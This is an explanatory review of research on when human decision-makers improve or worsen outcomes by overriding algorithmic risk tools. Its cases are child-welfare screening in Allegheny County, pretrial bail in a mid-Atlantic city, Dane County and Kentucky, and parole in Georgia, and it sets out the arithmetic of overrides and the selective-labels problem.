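# Human discretion over algorithmic tools: when it improves outcomes and when it worsens them

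## What discretion over an algorithm is and how its effect is measured

Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and firms often give their decision-makers a statistical tool's estimate or advice and leave them free to decide otherwise. That freedom is called *discretion*, or latitude. At the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, a screener takes a call that alleges neglect, checks the names against county records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county has used since 2016. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data about the family into a score from 1 to 20. The screener then decides whether to send an investigator ("screening in") or close the report ("screening out"). The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day.

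The score is a *prediction*, an estimate of how likely an outcome is, in this case that a judge will order a child's removal from the home within two years. Removal is the tool's *target*, the measurable event its designers chose to predict. The hotline has a wider purpose, which is to keep children safe, and a court order is only one recorded sign that a child was in danger.

For some calls, county policy attaches an action, called a *recommendation*, to the prediction. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes three displays. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects screen-in by default. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol"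 and the default is to screen out. For all other calls, the screener sees only the score. Supervisors can *override* a default, which means deciding a case differently from what the tool recommends, and they regularly do. Under an earlier version of the high-risk default, staff followed the recommendation on 61 percent of flagged calls between December 2016 and November 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019).

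*Adaptation* covers the ways people change their work around a tool, including overrides. Overrides are the easiest to count, but people may also ignore the tool, consult it only for hard cases, alter its inputs, or gain or lose skill over the years. Some Allegheny screeners, for instance, reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it produced its scores.

### From no tool to a binding rule

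Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, arranges the possible uses of an algorithm along a line with four settings:

1. No tool. The person decides without any algorithmic information.
2. Prediction only. The person sees a score and no advice about what to do with it.
3. Prediction with recommendation. The person sees a score and a suggested action, and still decides.
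4. Binding rule. The algorithm's output settles the matter.

Discretion over a tool exists only in the two middle settings. Allegheny County uses both, depending on the call. The difference matters because a recommendation contains a value judgment that a prediction lacks. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment scores arrested people on their risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula then combines those scores with factors such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehavior to recommend for or against cash bail, so another county could make the opposite recommendation from the same scores.

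Studies of algorithms and human decisions are often described in the same way even though they compare different settings. Those in which an algorithm outperforms judges compare judges deciding alone with the algorithm deciding alone, although few courts are choosing between those two. Studies of what happened after a court adopted a tool compare judges deciding alone with judges who see the tool's prediction, either by itself or with a recommendation. Albright studies the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction, and finds that it changes judges' bail decisions in Kentucky even when the prediction stays the same.

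There is an old argument for stopping short of the fourth setting. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws on the study of "street-level" officials such as judges, teachers and social workers. The public expects these officials to treat everyone by the same rules and also to respond to each person's circumstances. Discretion makes decisions more responsive but less consistent, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on which cases people choose to override.

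### The arithmetic of overrides

In a yes/no decision where both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a person who overrides the tool is right exactly when the tool is wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) starts from two identities. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the person rightly follows the tool plus the share in which they rightly override it. The tool's own accuracy is the share in which the person rightly follows it plus the share in which they wrongly override it. Subtracting the tool's accuracy from final accuracy leaves the share of correct overrides minus the share of wrong ones.

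Let *o* be the override rate, as a share of all cases, and *q* the share of overridden cases in which the tool was wrong. Then:

net gain in accuracy = *oq* − *o*(1 − *q*) = *o*(2*q* − 1)

Suppose a tool is right in 80 percent of 1,000 cases and a person overrides it in 100 of the 1,000.

| Share of overrides in which the tool was wrong (*q*) | Decisions corrected | Decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
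| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (overrides at random) | 20 | 80 | 74% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 86% |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 90% |

Someone who overrides at random corrects an error only one time in five, the tool's usual error rate, and so ends up with 60 fewer correct decisions than the tool alone. To break even, *q* must be 50 percent, so the tool must err two and a half times as often in the overridden cases as it does overall. The break-even rate stays at 50 percent as tools improve, but it gets harder to reach. With a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, the overridden cases must contain errors at ten times the usual rate. The tool in the example makes 200 mistakes, so a person who overrides more than 400 cases will do worse than the tool, even if they correct all 200.

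In two experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed, overriding the tool lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other. In the first, by Liu and colleagues, the tool was right about 67 percent of the time. Participants who saw static explanations of its advice correctly overrode it in 4.1 percent of cases and wrongly in 10.0 percent. Their *q*, the share of overrides that were correct, was 29 percent, slightly worse than if they had chosen which cases to override at random, and their overrides lowered accuracy by about six points. In the second, participants working without explanations had a weaker tool, right 57 percent of the time, and overrode it far more often, correctly in 21.4 percent of cases and wrongly in 19.0 percent. Their *q* was 53 percent, and their overrides raised accuracy by 2.4 points. A gain that small may reflect luck rather than skill. For example, if a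 tool gets seven of ten cases right and a person overrides three at random, the person still beats the tool about 18 percent of the time.

Errors rarely do equal harm, and unequal harms change the threshold. Allegheny County wants its tool to reduce both missed dangers and needless investigations. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a child in danger is four times as bad as investigating a family without cause. A worker who overrides "screen out" prevents four units of harm if the tool was wrong and adds one if it was right, so the override breaks even when 4*q* = 1 − *q*, at a *q* of 20 percent. Overriding "screen in" risks the more harmful error, so *q* must reach 80 percent. In general, the break-even *q* is the harm from the error that the override risks, divided by the sum of the harms from both errors.

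Evaluators therefore need to weight each kind of error, not just count right and wrong overrides, to judge whether discretion helped. Their judgment also depends on what the recommendations already take into account. If one in five of the tool's screen-outs were wrong in this example, a worker could overturn screen-outs at random and do no net harm, which would reflect a badly placed cut-off more than the worker's skill.

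### Why people depart from a tool

One reason is *private information*, facts that the person can see and the algorithm cannot. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for evidence of it at Georgia State University, where five specially trained advisers worked with 520 students and used software that flagged academic risk. The advisers logged what they did in 5,269 meetings. Among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, the advisers' choice of intervention was still related to later grades and persistence for five kinds of intervention, which made up about two-thirds of what the advisers did. Their notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, which are the kinds of private information one would expect advisers to use. The test can show only that expertise is plausible, because the researchers prove that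 observational data alone cannot establish that an adviser's action was expertly targeted.

People also depart from a tool's advice through misjudgment. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a tool's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) contrasts this with *automation bias*, which is following a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong. Automation bias can mean acting on a bad recommendation or overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. Aversion leads to too many overrides and automation bias to too few, and the same workforce can have both problems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a subtler mistake, double counting, in which people treat a tool's advice as independent of what they already know, even though both rest partly on the same evidence.

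People may also override a score because their aims differ from the model's target. A hotline worker may accept that a score accurately predicts the risk of removal and still decide against it, because they also consider the agency's resources, recent investigations of the same family and what the caller said. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for the gap between what a model predicts and everything the decision-maker cares about. In such cases *q* is a doubtful measure, because it scores each override against the model's target, and an override that counts as a mistake by that standard can still serve the purpose of the decision.

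Finally, personal incentives discourage both good and bad overrides. Albright points out that if a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame passes to whoever designed the recommendation. A judge who overrode the recommendation would take the blame alone. Some Allegheny screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it.

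These reasons are difficult to tell apart, even by asking people. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers explained their departures from the tool by saying it lacked contextual knowledge. A worker who was simply mistaken would give the same explanation as one with real private information.

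*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) takes the analysis further with data from the Swedish Public Employment Service. The agency's algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends support programs for those with the worst prospects. The policy aims to help the people most at risk and to raise overall employment. These aims coincide only if the programs help the people with the worst prospects most. Even if its predictions were perfect, the algorithm could therefore recommend the programs to the wrong people.

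Rambjer compared caseworkers' decisions in 2022 with what strict adherence to the algorithm would have produced. Among jobseekers left to search on their own, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' decisions, which suggests they withheld support from more of the people who needed it. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. But when caseworkers assigned people to search alone and recorded "high reemployment probability" as the reason, those people found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer infers that poor prediction cannot be the whole explanation and that caseworkers were also pursuing other aims. This is reasonable, though doing better than random selection is only weak evidence of predictive skill. If the other aim was to place people where a program would help them most, the caseworkers failed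 on average, because their departures from the algorithm were also associated with lower employment.

### What a study has to compare

Measuring the effect of an override requires knowing whether the tool was wrong, and often nobody can find out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that when a judge refuses bail, no one learns what the defendant would have done if released. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the outcome is observable only for some decisions and the decision-maker determines which. If a judge releases someone whom the tool would have detained, the outcome will show who was right, but if the judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, there is no data for estimating *q*. Using the outcomes of released defendants who look similar on paper is risky, because the judge may have detained the others for reasons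 that aren't recorded. These unrecorded reasons compound the difficulty, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, so the private information that could justify an override also makes it harder to check. One way around the problem is to compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, as the research on bail in a large US city does.

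The measured effect of discretion depends on whether the person and tool together are compared with the person alone or the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. The combination was therefore 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In the same experiment's bird-identification task, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Only the bird task is a case of *complementarity*, in which person and tool together do better than either alone.

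The hotel pattern is the more common one. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the tool. In an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering newer experiments with generative AI, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found much the same, with a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. Fewer than a tenth of the update's 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so most of those experiments could not have detected a shortfall.

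These averages come from experiments that score people on outcomes the researchers chose, which leaves little room for different aims. Field results can differ. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a trial in Dane County in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in about half of bail hearings, chosen at random. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's advice in 30 percent of hearings without it and about 25 percent with it, so the advice influenced some decisions, but it did not make them more accurate. Measured against missed court dates and new violent crime, the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because it would have required cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A study that compared the judge using the tool only with the tool alone would have reported a benefit from combining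 them, even though the judge did just as well without the tool.

Even a randomized trial may not show how a tool affects decisions in everyday use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who begins to respond to a tool only after seeing it in a large enough share of past cases. If real judges behave that way, a trial in which they see the tool's score in half of hearings could miss an effect that would appear if they saw it in every hearing.

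## Bail in a large US city: judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges who overrode a large mid-Atlantic city's risk tool with how the tool would have done alone. They addressed the selective labels problem by estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and 10 percent did better.

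### The court and its tool

For each person arrested, the city's pretrial services agency gives the judge a report with two scores from 1 to 6. One predicts whether the person will miss a court date, and the other whether police will arrest them for a new crime before the case ends. The study counts either event as *misconduct*. Both scores come from a points system based on factors such as age, criminal record, current charges and whether the person is already on probation. A new-crime score of 6 produces a recommendation to detain, and any lower score a recommendation to release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

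The report also contains facts that don't count toward the risk score, including the defendant's address, details of the alleged offense and any warning from a pretrial officer, such as that the defendant is threatening a witness. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. The information they have beyond what the score uses is therefore mostly a few lines of text, and they have little chance to question or observe the defendant.

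The study covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges released 54 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing, so they overrode it in 18 percent of all cases. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detain, which shows that judges did pay attention to the tool.

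In these data, whether a case counts as an override depends on whether the defendant was actually detained or released, whatever the judge intended. Defendants given money bail count as released if they pay it and detained if they cannot. Of the defendants released against a recommendation to detain, 82 percent were released on money bail, so whether their cases counted as overrides depended partly on whether they could raise the money.

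### How to compare a judge with the tool

It would be unfair to compare judges by misconduct alone. A judge who releases more people will normally release some riskier ones, even if that judge predicts as well as anyone. Angelova and colleagues therefore hold the release rate fixed:

1. Find the share of defendants the judge releases, and the share of those released who commit misconduct.
2. Rank all defendants by the tool's score and move the cut-off until the tool would release the same share as the judge.
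3. Estimate the misconduct rate among the people the tool would release at that cut-off.
4. Subtract the tool's misconduct rate from the judge's.

A positive difference means that the judge's departures from the tool raised misconduct. The difference reflects only disagreement about which defendants are riskier, so a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does gets a difference of zero, even if the judge wants to release more or fewer of them than the city recommends.

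Step 3 is the difficult one, because the judge jailed some of the people whom the tool would release. The court's rota offers a way around this, since judges work in shifts and defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to them almost at random. Once the analysis adjusts for the shift, each judge sees a similar mix of people. The researchers checked this and found that defendants' recorded characteristics did not predict whether they drew a strict or a lenient judge.

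If one judge released every defendant whose score fell below a given cut-off, that judge's misconduct rate for the group would be the rate the tool would produce at that cut-off. The rate would apply to every judge's caseload because the caseloads are alike. Where no judge releases everyone in the group, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge released, fit a line through the points, and use the line's value at 100 percent as the estimate.

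Here is an example with invented judges. Judge A releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them (16 percent) commit misconduct. To match that release rate, the tool would release the 800 people with the lowest scores. Two other judges have each handled many defendants with scores in that low range:

| | Share of low-score defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
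| Judge B | 80% | 11% |
| Judge C | 90% | 12% |
| Line extended to full release | 100% | 13% |

Following the tool would therefore have led to 104 cases of misconduct (13 percent of 800), and Judge A's choices led to 24 more, a difference of 3 percentage points. The 13 percent is the study's actual estimate for a tool that releases 80 percent of defendants. Its estimates range from 11.5 percent if the tool releases 69 percent of defendants to 14.7 percent if it releases all of them.

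### Most judges did worse than the tool

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool's ranking at the same release rates. That is a substantial difference relative to the average rate of 15.9 percent, and the researchers estimate that following the ranking would have prevented about 300 offenses a year. The 2.4-point figure comes from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the published article, Angelova and colleagues give the same conclusions about the share of judges who did worse and better than the tool, and also report that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

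The tool was probably not very hard to outperform. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six other pretrial tools, which gave a higher score to someone who went on to commit misconduct than to someone who did not 64 to 73 percent of the time. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. Angelova and colleagues built a more sophisticated model from the same inputs as the city's tool. It lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and they estimate that 95 percent of judges did worse than that model.

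The 90 percent figure is an estimate. In the raw data, 76 percent of judges had higher rates of defendant misconduct than the tool. Many judges handled too few cases to measure their rates precisely, so luck makes some look better or worse than they are. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that the judges' true differences from the tool follow a bell curve, which raised the share to 90 percent. A second correction method gave 92 percent.

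The differences among judges partly persist over time, so luck does not explain all of them. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose predicted gap with the tool was one point larger than another's in the earlier half had, on average, a gap 0.69 points larger in the later half.

Nearly 70 percent of judges appeared to do no better than a lottery that released the same number of people. This is the study's most striking result but also its least certain. The table compares the main estimates with those from other versions of the analysis.

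| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than a lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants charged with felonies | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants with lesser charges | 81% | 80% |

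The share of judges who do worse than the tool is above three-quarters throughout. The share who do worse than a lottery ranges from 14 to 92 percent, so it seems safer to conclude that most judges' overrides did harm than that most judges did worse than a lottery.

### What the better judges did differently

To look for causes, Angelova and colleagues classed 19 of the judges as "high-skill" and 43 as "low-skill". The high-skill group includes every judge whose results were not clearly worse than the tool's, so it is larger than the estimated 10 percent who beat the tool. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

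High-skill judges overrode the tool at least as often as low-skill judges. Both groups had similar release rates at every score and gave similar weight to the facts that the tool uses. The researchers then built a model of each group's decisions using only those facts. If the judges had always decided as their group's model predicted, the two groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly above the tool's. In practice, the high-skill judges did 1.7 percentage points better than their model, and the low-skill judges did 2.8 points worse than theirs.

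Angelova and colleagues infer that the groups differ in how they use private information. Some difference between the real judges and their imitations was inevitable, because the researchers had sorted the judges by performance. It is also unclear what information the high-skill judges used that the tool lacked. Adding the other facts in the report to the imitation model explained little more of either group's performance, even though the judges mostly decide from that report.

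The two groups treated some facts differently, which may help explain their different results. Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than a comparable defendant without one, even though such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. The difference was 3 points for high-skill judges. Low-skill judges also gave too little weight to pretrial officers' warnings, which do predict misconduct.

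Low-skill judges set money bail 10 percentage points more often than high-skill judges did for defendants with the same risk score. To use money bail well, a judge has to guess what each defendant can afford, which is not in the report. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.

Low-skill and high-skill judges also reacted differently to shocking cases. Judges sometimes see a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.064). Across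 all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Release rates recovered by the fourth shift, and misconduct among those released did not measurably fall in the meantime, so the change looks more like a temporary reaction than learning.

Only one of the background characteristics examined, past work in law enforcement, was related to skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their defendants' misconduct rates, measured relative to the tool, were 2.5 percentage points higher than those of other judges' defendants. Experience, a law degree, party registration and past work as a prosecutor made no clear difference. The study tested several characteristics on only 62 judges, so this link could have arisen by chance, although the evidence for the difference in misconduct rates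 is fairly strong.

In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much various factors matter when they decide whether to set money bail. High-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. The answers fit the court records, but the survey is small, so it adds only modest support.

### Could something other than poor prediction explain the result?

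The method assumes that misconduct is the only thing a judge should try to prevent. That assumption is more reasonable here than in most courts, because the law in this city lets bail judges consider only facts that bear on the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania, by contrast, may pursue several aims. Bail judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each offense by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool, almost the same share as without the weighting.

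The low-skill judges also do not seem to have given up accuracy for racial fairness. The researchers compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct and found that about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the tool would have had. High-skill judges were more likely to be in this group.

Other aims are harder to rule out. A judge may want to keep a parent at home, or to avoid the kind of blame that Albright thinks influences bail decisions in Kentucky. Angelova and colleagues looked for hidden aims by repeating the analysis by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In each group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool. This test would not detect an aim that judges pursue in all of those groups. The researchers acknowledge that a judge with such an aim would still be failing at the task the law sets, but not because of poor prediction.

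The extrapolation is a more serious worry. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7 percent with everyone released, as the fitted line implies, only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Yet the tool had recommended detention for two-fifths of the detained defendants, and 29 percent of the defendants released despite such a recommendation committed misconduct.

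Judges may have jailed the safer people, or the line may be slightly too low at its far end. The 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 15.7 percent, the rate for jailed defendants would be about 15 percent, close to the rate for those released.

This uncertainty matters most for the comparison with a lottery, which depends on the 14.7 percent. Comparing judges with the tool requires less extrapolation, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumed the worst about the remaining defendants under the tool. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. Without the rota, assuming the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant would put the share of judges who did worse anywhere from 0 to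 98 percent.

The method also rests on the assumption that the conditions of release don't affect whether a defendant commits misconduct. But high-skill judges ordered more treatment and supervision. If those measures work, some of these judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release comes from setting conditions that prevent misconduct.

The same difficulty arises in a study of parole in Georgia, though its results look more favorable to discretion. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 parolees whose scores lay near a boundary between supervision levels. Officers assigned 1,254 of them to a stricter level than the tool recommended and 941 to a lighter one. Using what they describe as random assignment of officers to parolees, the researchers found that stricter overrides reduced new arrests and lighter ones had no significant effect.

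This pattern would appear if officers knew which parolees needed closer supervision. It might also appear if they chose badly, provided that closer supervision reduces arrests among parolees in general. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same extra supervision to parolees chosen by the tool or at random. The parole study's results do not contradict the bail study, because they concern the effect of changing someone's supervision more than the officer's ability to pick the right person.

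### Why the Dane County trial points the other way

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that comparisons of judges with risk tools have given mixed results overall. The clearest contrast with the mid-Atlantic city is the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. There, the Public Safety Assessment did not make the judge more accurate, and on its own it would have made more mistakes than the judge. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

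Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with missing outcomes differently in the trial. The judge saw the tool's advice in a randomly chosen set of hearings, so the hearings with and without advice should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released without cash bail. Suppose that, per 100 hearings, the judge releases 62 such people without the tool and 60 with it. With the tool, the judge must then have required cash bail from two more people who did not need it. The researchers can measure this change in the number of needless bail orders without knowing which orders were needless and without extrapolating beyond the data.

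The tool never made the decision alone, so its performance is harder to establish. The judge and the tool disagreed in 516 of the 1,891 hearings. In 357 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it, so the outcome is on record. In the other 159, the judge required cash bail against the tool's advice, so the outcome is missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the range of results consistent with the data, which was narrow enough to show that the tool did worse than the judge on two of the three outcomes it predicts. They also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge too.

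The two studies differ in what they compare and in how strict the tools were:

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Release or detention | Release with or without cash bail |
| Judges without the tool | Not observed | About half of hearings |
| Tool alone | Estimated at each judge's release rate | Range estimated at the tool's own cut-off |
| Tool recommended the harsher option | 15% of cases | 36% of cases |
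| Judges chose the harsher option | 17% of cases | 25% of cases |
| Fewer mistakes | Tool, against most judges | Judge |

The conclusions probably differ because of the cut-off. Dane County's tool recommended cash bail far more often than the judge imposed it, which would explain its many needless bail recommendations. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its cut-off is too strict. Angelova and colleagues remove this problem by moving the cut-off to match each judge, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the tool's recommendations as they stand. The Dane County result also gives a needless bail order the same weight as a missed offense. Someone who considered a missed violent crime much worse might prefer the stricter tool.

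By the study's estimates, following the city's tool at its own cut-off would also have meant fewer people in jail and less misconduct, so the choice of method does not explain everything. The tool would have released 84.5 percent of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent. The judges released 83 percent, with a rate of 15.9 percent.

The remaining possible explanations are differences between the tools and between the judges. The mid-Atlantic city developed its tool locally, tested it on its own defendants and updated it several times, which may have helped. The Dane County results are not broken down by judge, so they would also fit a court whose judges are as good as the city's best tenth. All of the city's judges could see the tool, so the city's data cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

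## Kentucky bail: what changes when a score comes with a recommendation

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city always received a score and its recommendation together, so their response to the tool could reflect either one. Kentucky judges already had access to risk levels when a new law in June 2011 attached a recommendation to some of those levels. Albright used this change to measure the effect of the recommendation alone.

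### The law of June 2011

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer fills in a checklist of 12 yes/no questions and phones a judge within 24 hours. The answers add up to a score from 0 to 24. Being charged with a new offense while another case is pending adds seven points, the most of any item, and a past felony conviction adds one. The officer tells the judge only whether the defendant's risk is low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge also hears the charges and a description of the incident, and decides in a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

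The main question is whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. Albright calls a decision not to require money "lenient bail". *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County who faced drug, traffic and gun charges in 2018. He could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The 2011 law, House Bill 463, was a response to the state's growing incarcerated population. It recommended lenient bail for every defendant with a low or moderate risk level and made no recommendation for the rest. The checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason over the phone, and a couple of words like "flight risk" were enough.

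The legislature recommended much more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90 percent of cases had a low or moderate risk level, but only 32 percent had been getting lenient bail. The legislature recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have matched existing practice.

### Information or blame

Albright sets out two theories of how judges might respond to a recommendation. If it matters only as information, a judge who already knows that a defendant is "moderate risk" learns nothing from it, and decisions should not change. If it also protects the judge from blame, lenient bail should become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stay the same for high-risk ones.

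In the blame model, judges worry about their reputations, and selective labels hide one kind of mistake. Everybody can see a release that ends in a new crime, but nobody can identify a needless detention. The judge therefore sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone.

Suppose a defendant given lenient bail has a 15 percent chance of misconduct, and the judge would bear 10 units of blame for it. The expected loss from leniency is 1.5. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail 40 percent of the time, at a loss of 3 units, so its expected loss is 1.2 and the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation then reduces the blame from 10 units to 7, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.05 and the judge chooses lenient bail, although nothing about the defendant has changed.

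The two theories are a little harder to separate than this suggests, because the recommendation could also give judges information. "Moderate" is a relative label with no percentage attached, so a judge who had overestimated the danger could learn from the recommendation that the legislature considered that level of risk acceptable.

### Two ways to isolate the recommendation

Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. They exclude offenses for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered the mix of defendants.

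One design, *difference-in-differences*, compares how two groups changed over time. Low- and moderate-risk cases gained a recommendation in June 2011 and high-risk cases did not, so the high-risk group indicates what would have happened without one. Lenient bail rose about 15 percentage points more in the group that gained the recommendation, an increase of about half from its starting rate of 31 percent. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of cases.

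The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Albright found no sign that they were diverging before the law, but the state had revised its checklist in March, which left less than three months of usable earlier data.

The other design, *difference-in-discontinuities*, uses only cases near a boundary. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are very similar, but after the law only a score of 13 came with a recommendation. Defendants with 13 points were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high" and were less likely to have a felony record. Both differences existed before the law, so subtracting the earlier gap between the two groups from the later one should remove their effect.

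| Extra lenient bail just below the boundary | Before the law | After the law | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate/high boundary (13 against 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low/moderate boundary (5 against 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

One difficulty remains. The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing the label for the first time. The lower boundary helps here, because defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation and only the label differed. Albright reasons as follows:

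1. The label's effect at the lower boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who heard the label always reacted to it in the same way, they must have heard it in about 80 percent of the earlier cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).
2. At the upper boundary, the gap before the law was 6.5 points with the label in use 80 percent of the time. The label's full effect there can therefore be at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8).
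3. Newly hearing the label in the other 20 percent of cases added at most 1.6 points.
4. The recommendation itself accounts for the rest, between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

Just above the boundary, 16 percent of defendants got lenient bail, so the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail for these marginal cases by roughly 30 to 40 percent. That range allows for the confusion with labels but not for chance. The 2.0-point change at the lower boundary is not statistically significant, and the figures from before the law are noisy, so the real effect could lie outside the range.

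A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had a score of zero, about 7 percent of cases. Judges can tell without a checklist that someone with a minor charge and no record is low risk. Yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, which is difficult to explain if recommendations only inform judges about risk.

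The evidence that judges followed the recommendation specifically to avoid blame is weaker. They might also have followed it out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason. Albright's paper describes the results as consistent with reduced liability, and the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers more broadly to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

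Other evidence does suggest that blame matters. Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote, which they would not have done if they had been responding to better information.

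### When a tool should stay silent

Good advice can lead to bad decisions if the person deciding has more to lose by going against it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who weighs the two kinds of error exactly as the tool's designer does, except that a mistake is worse for the judge if it went against the tool's recommendation. The added penalty could come from an audit or public criticism. It could also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure losses relative to the recommended action.

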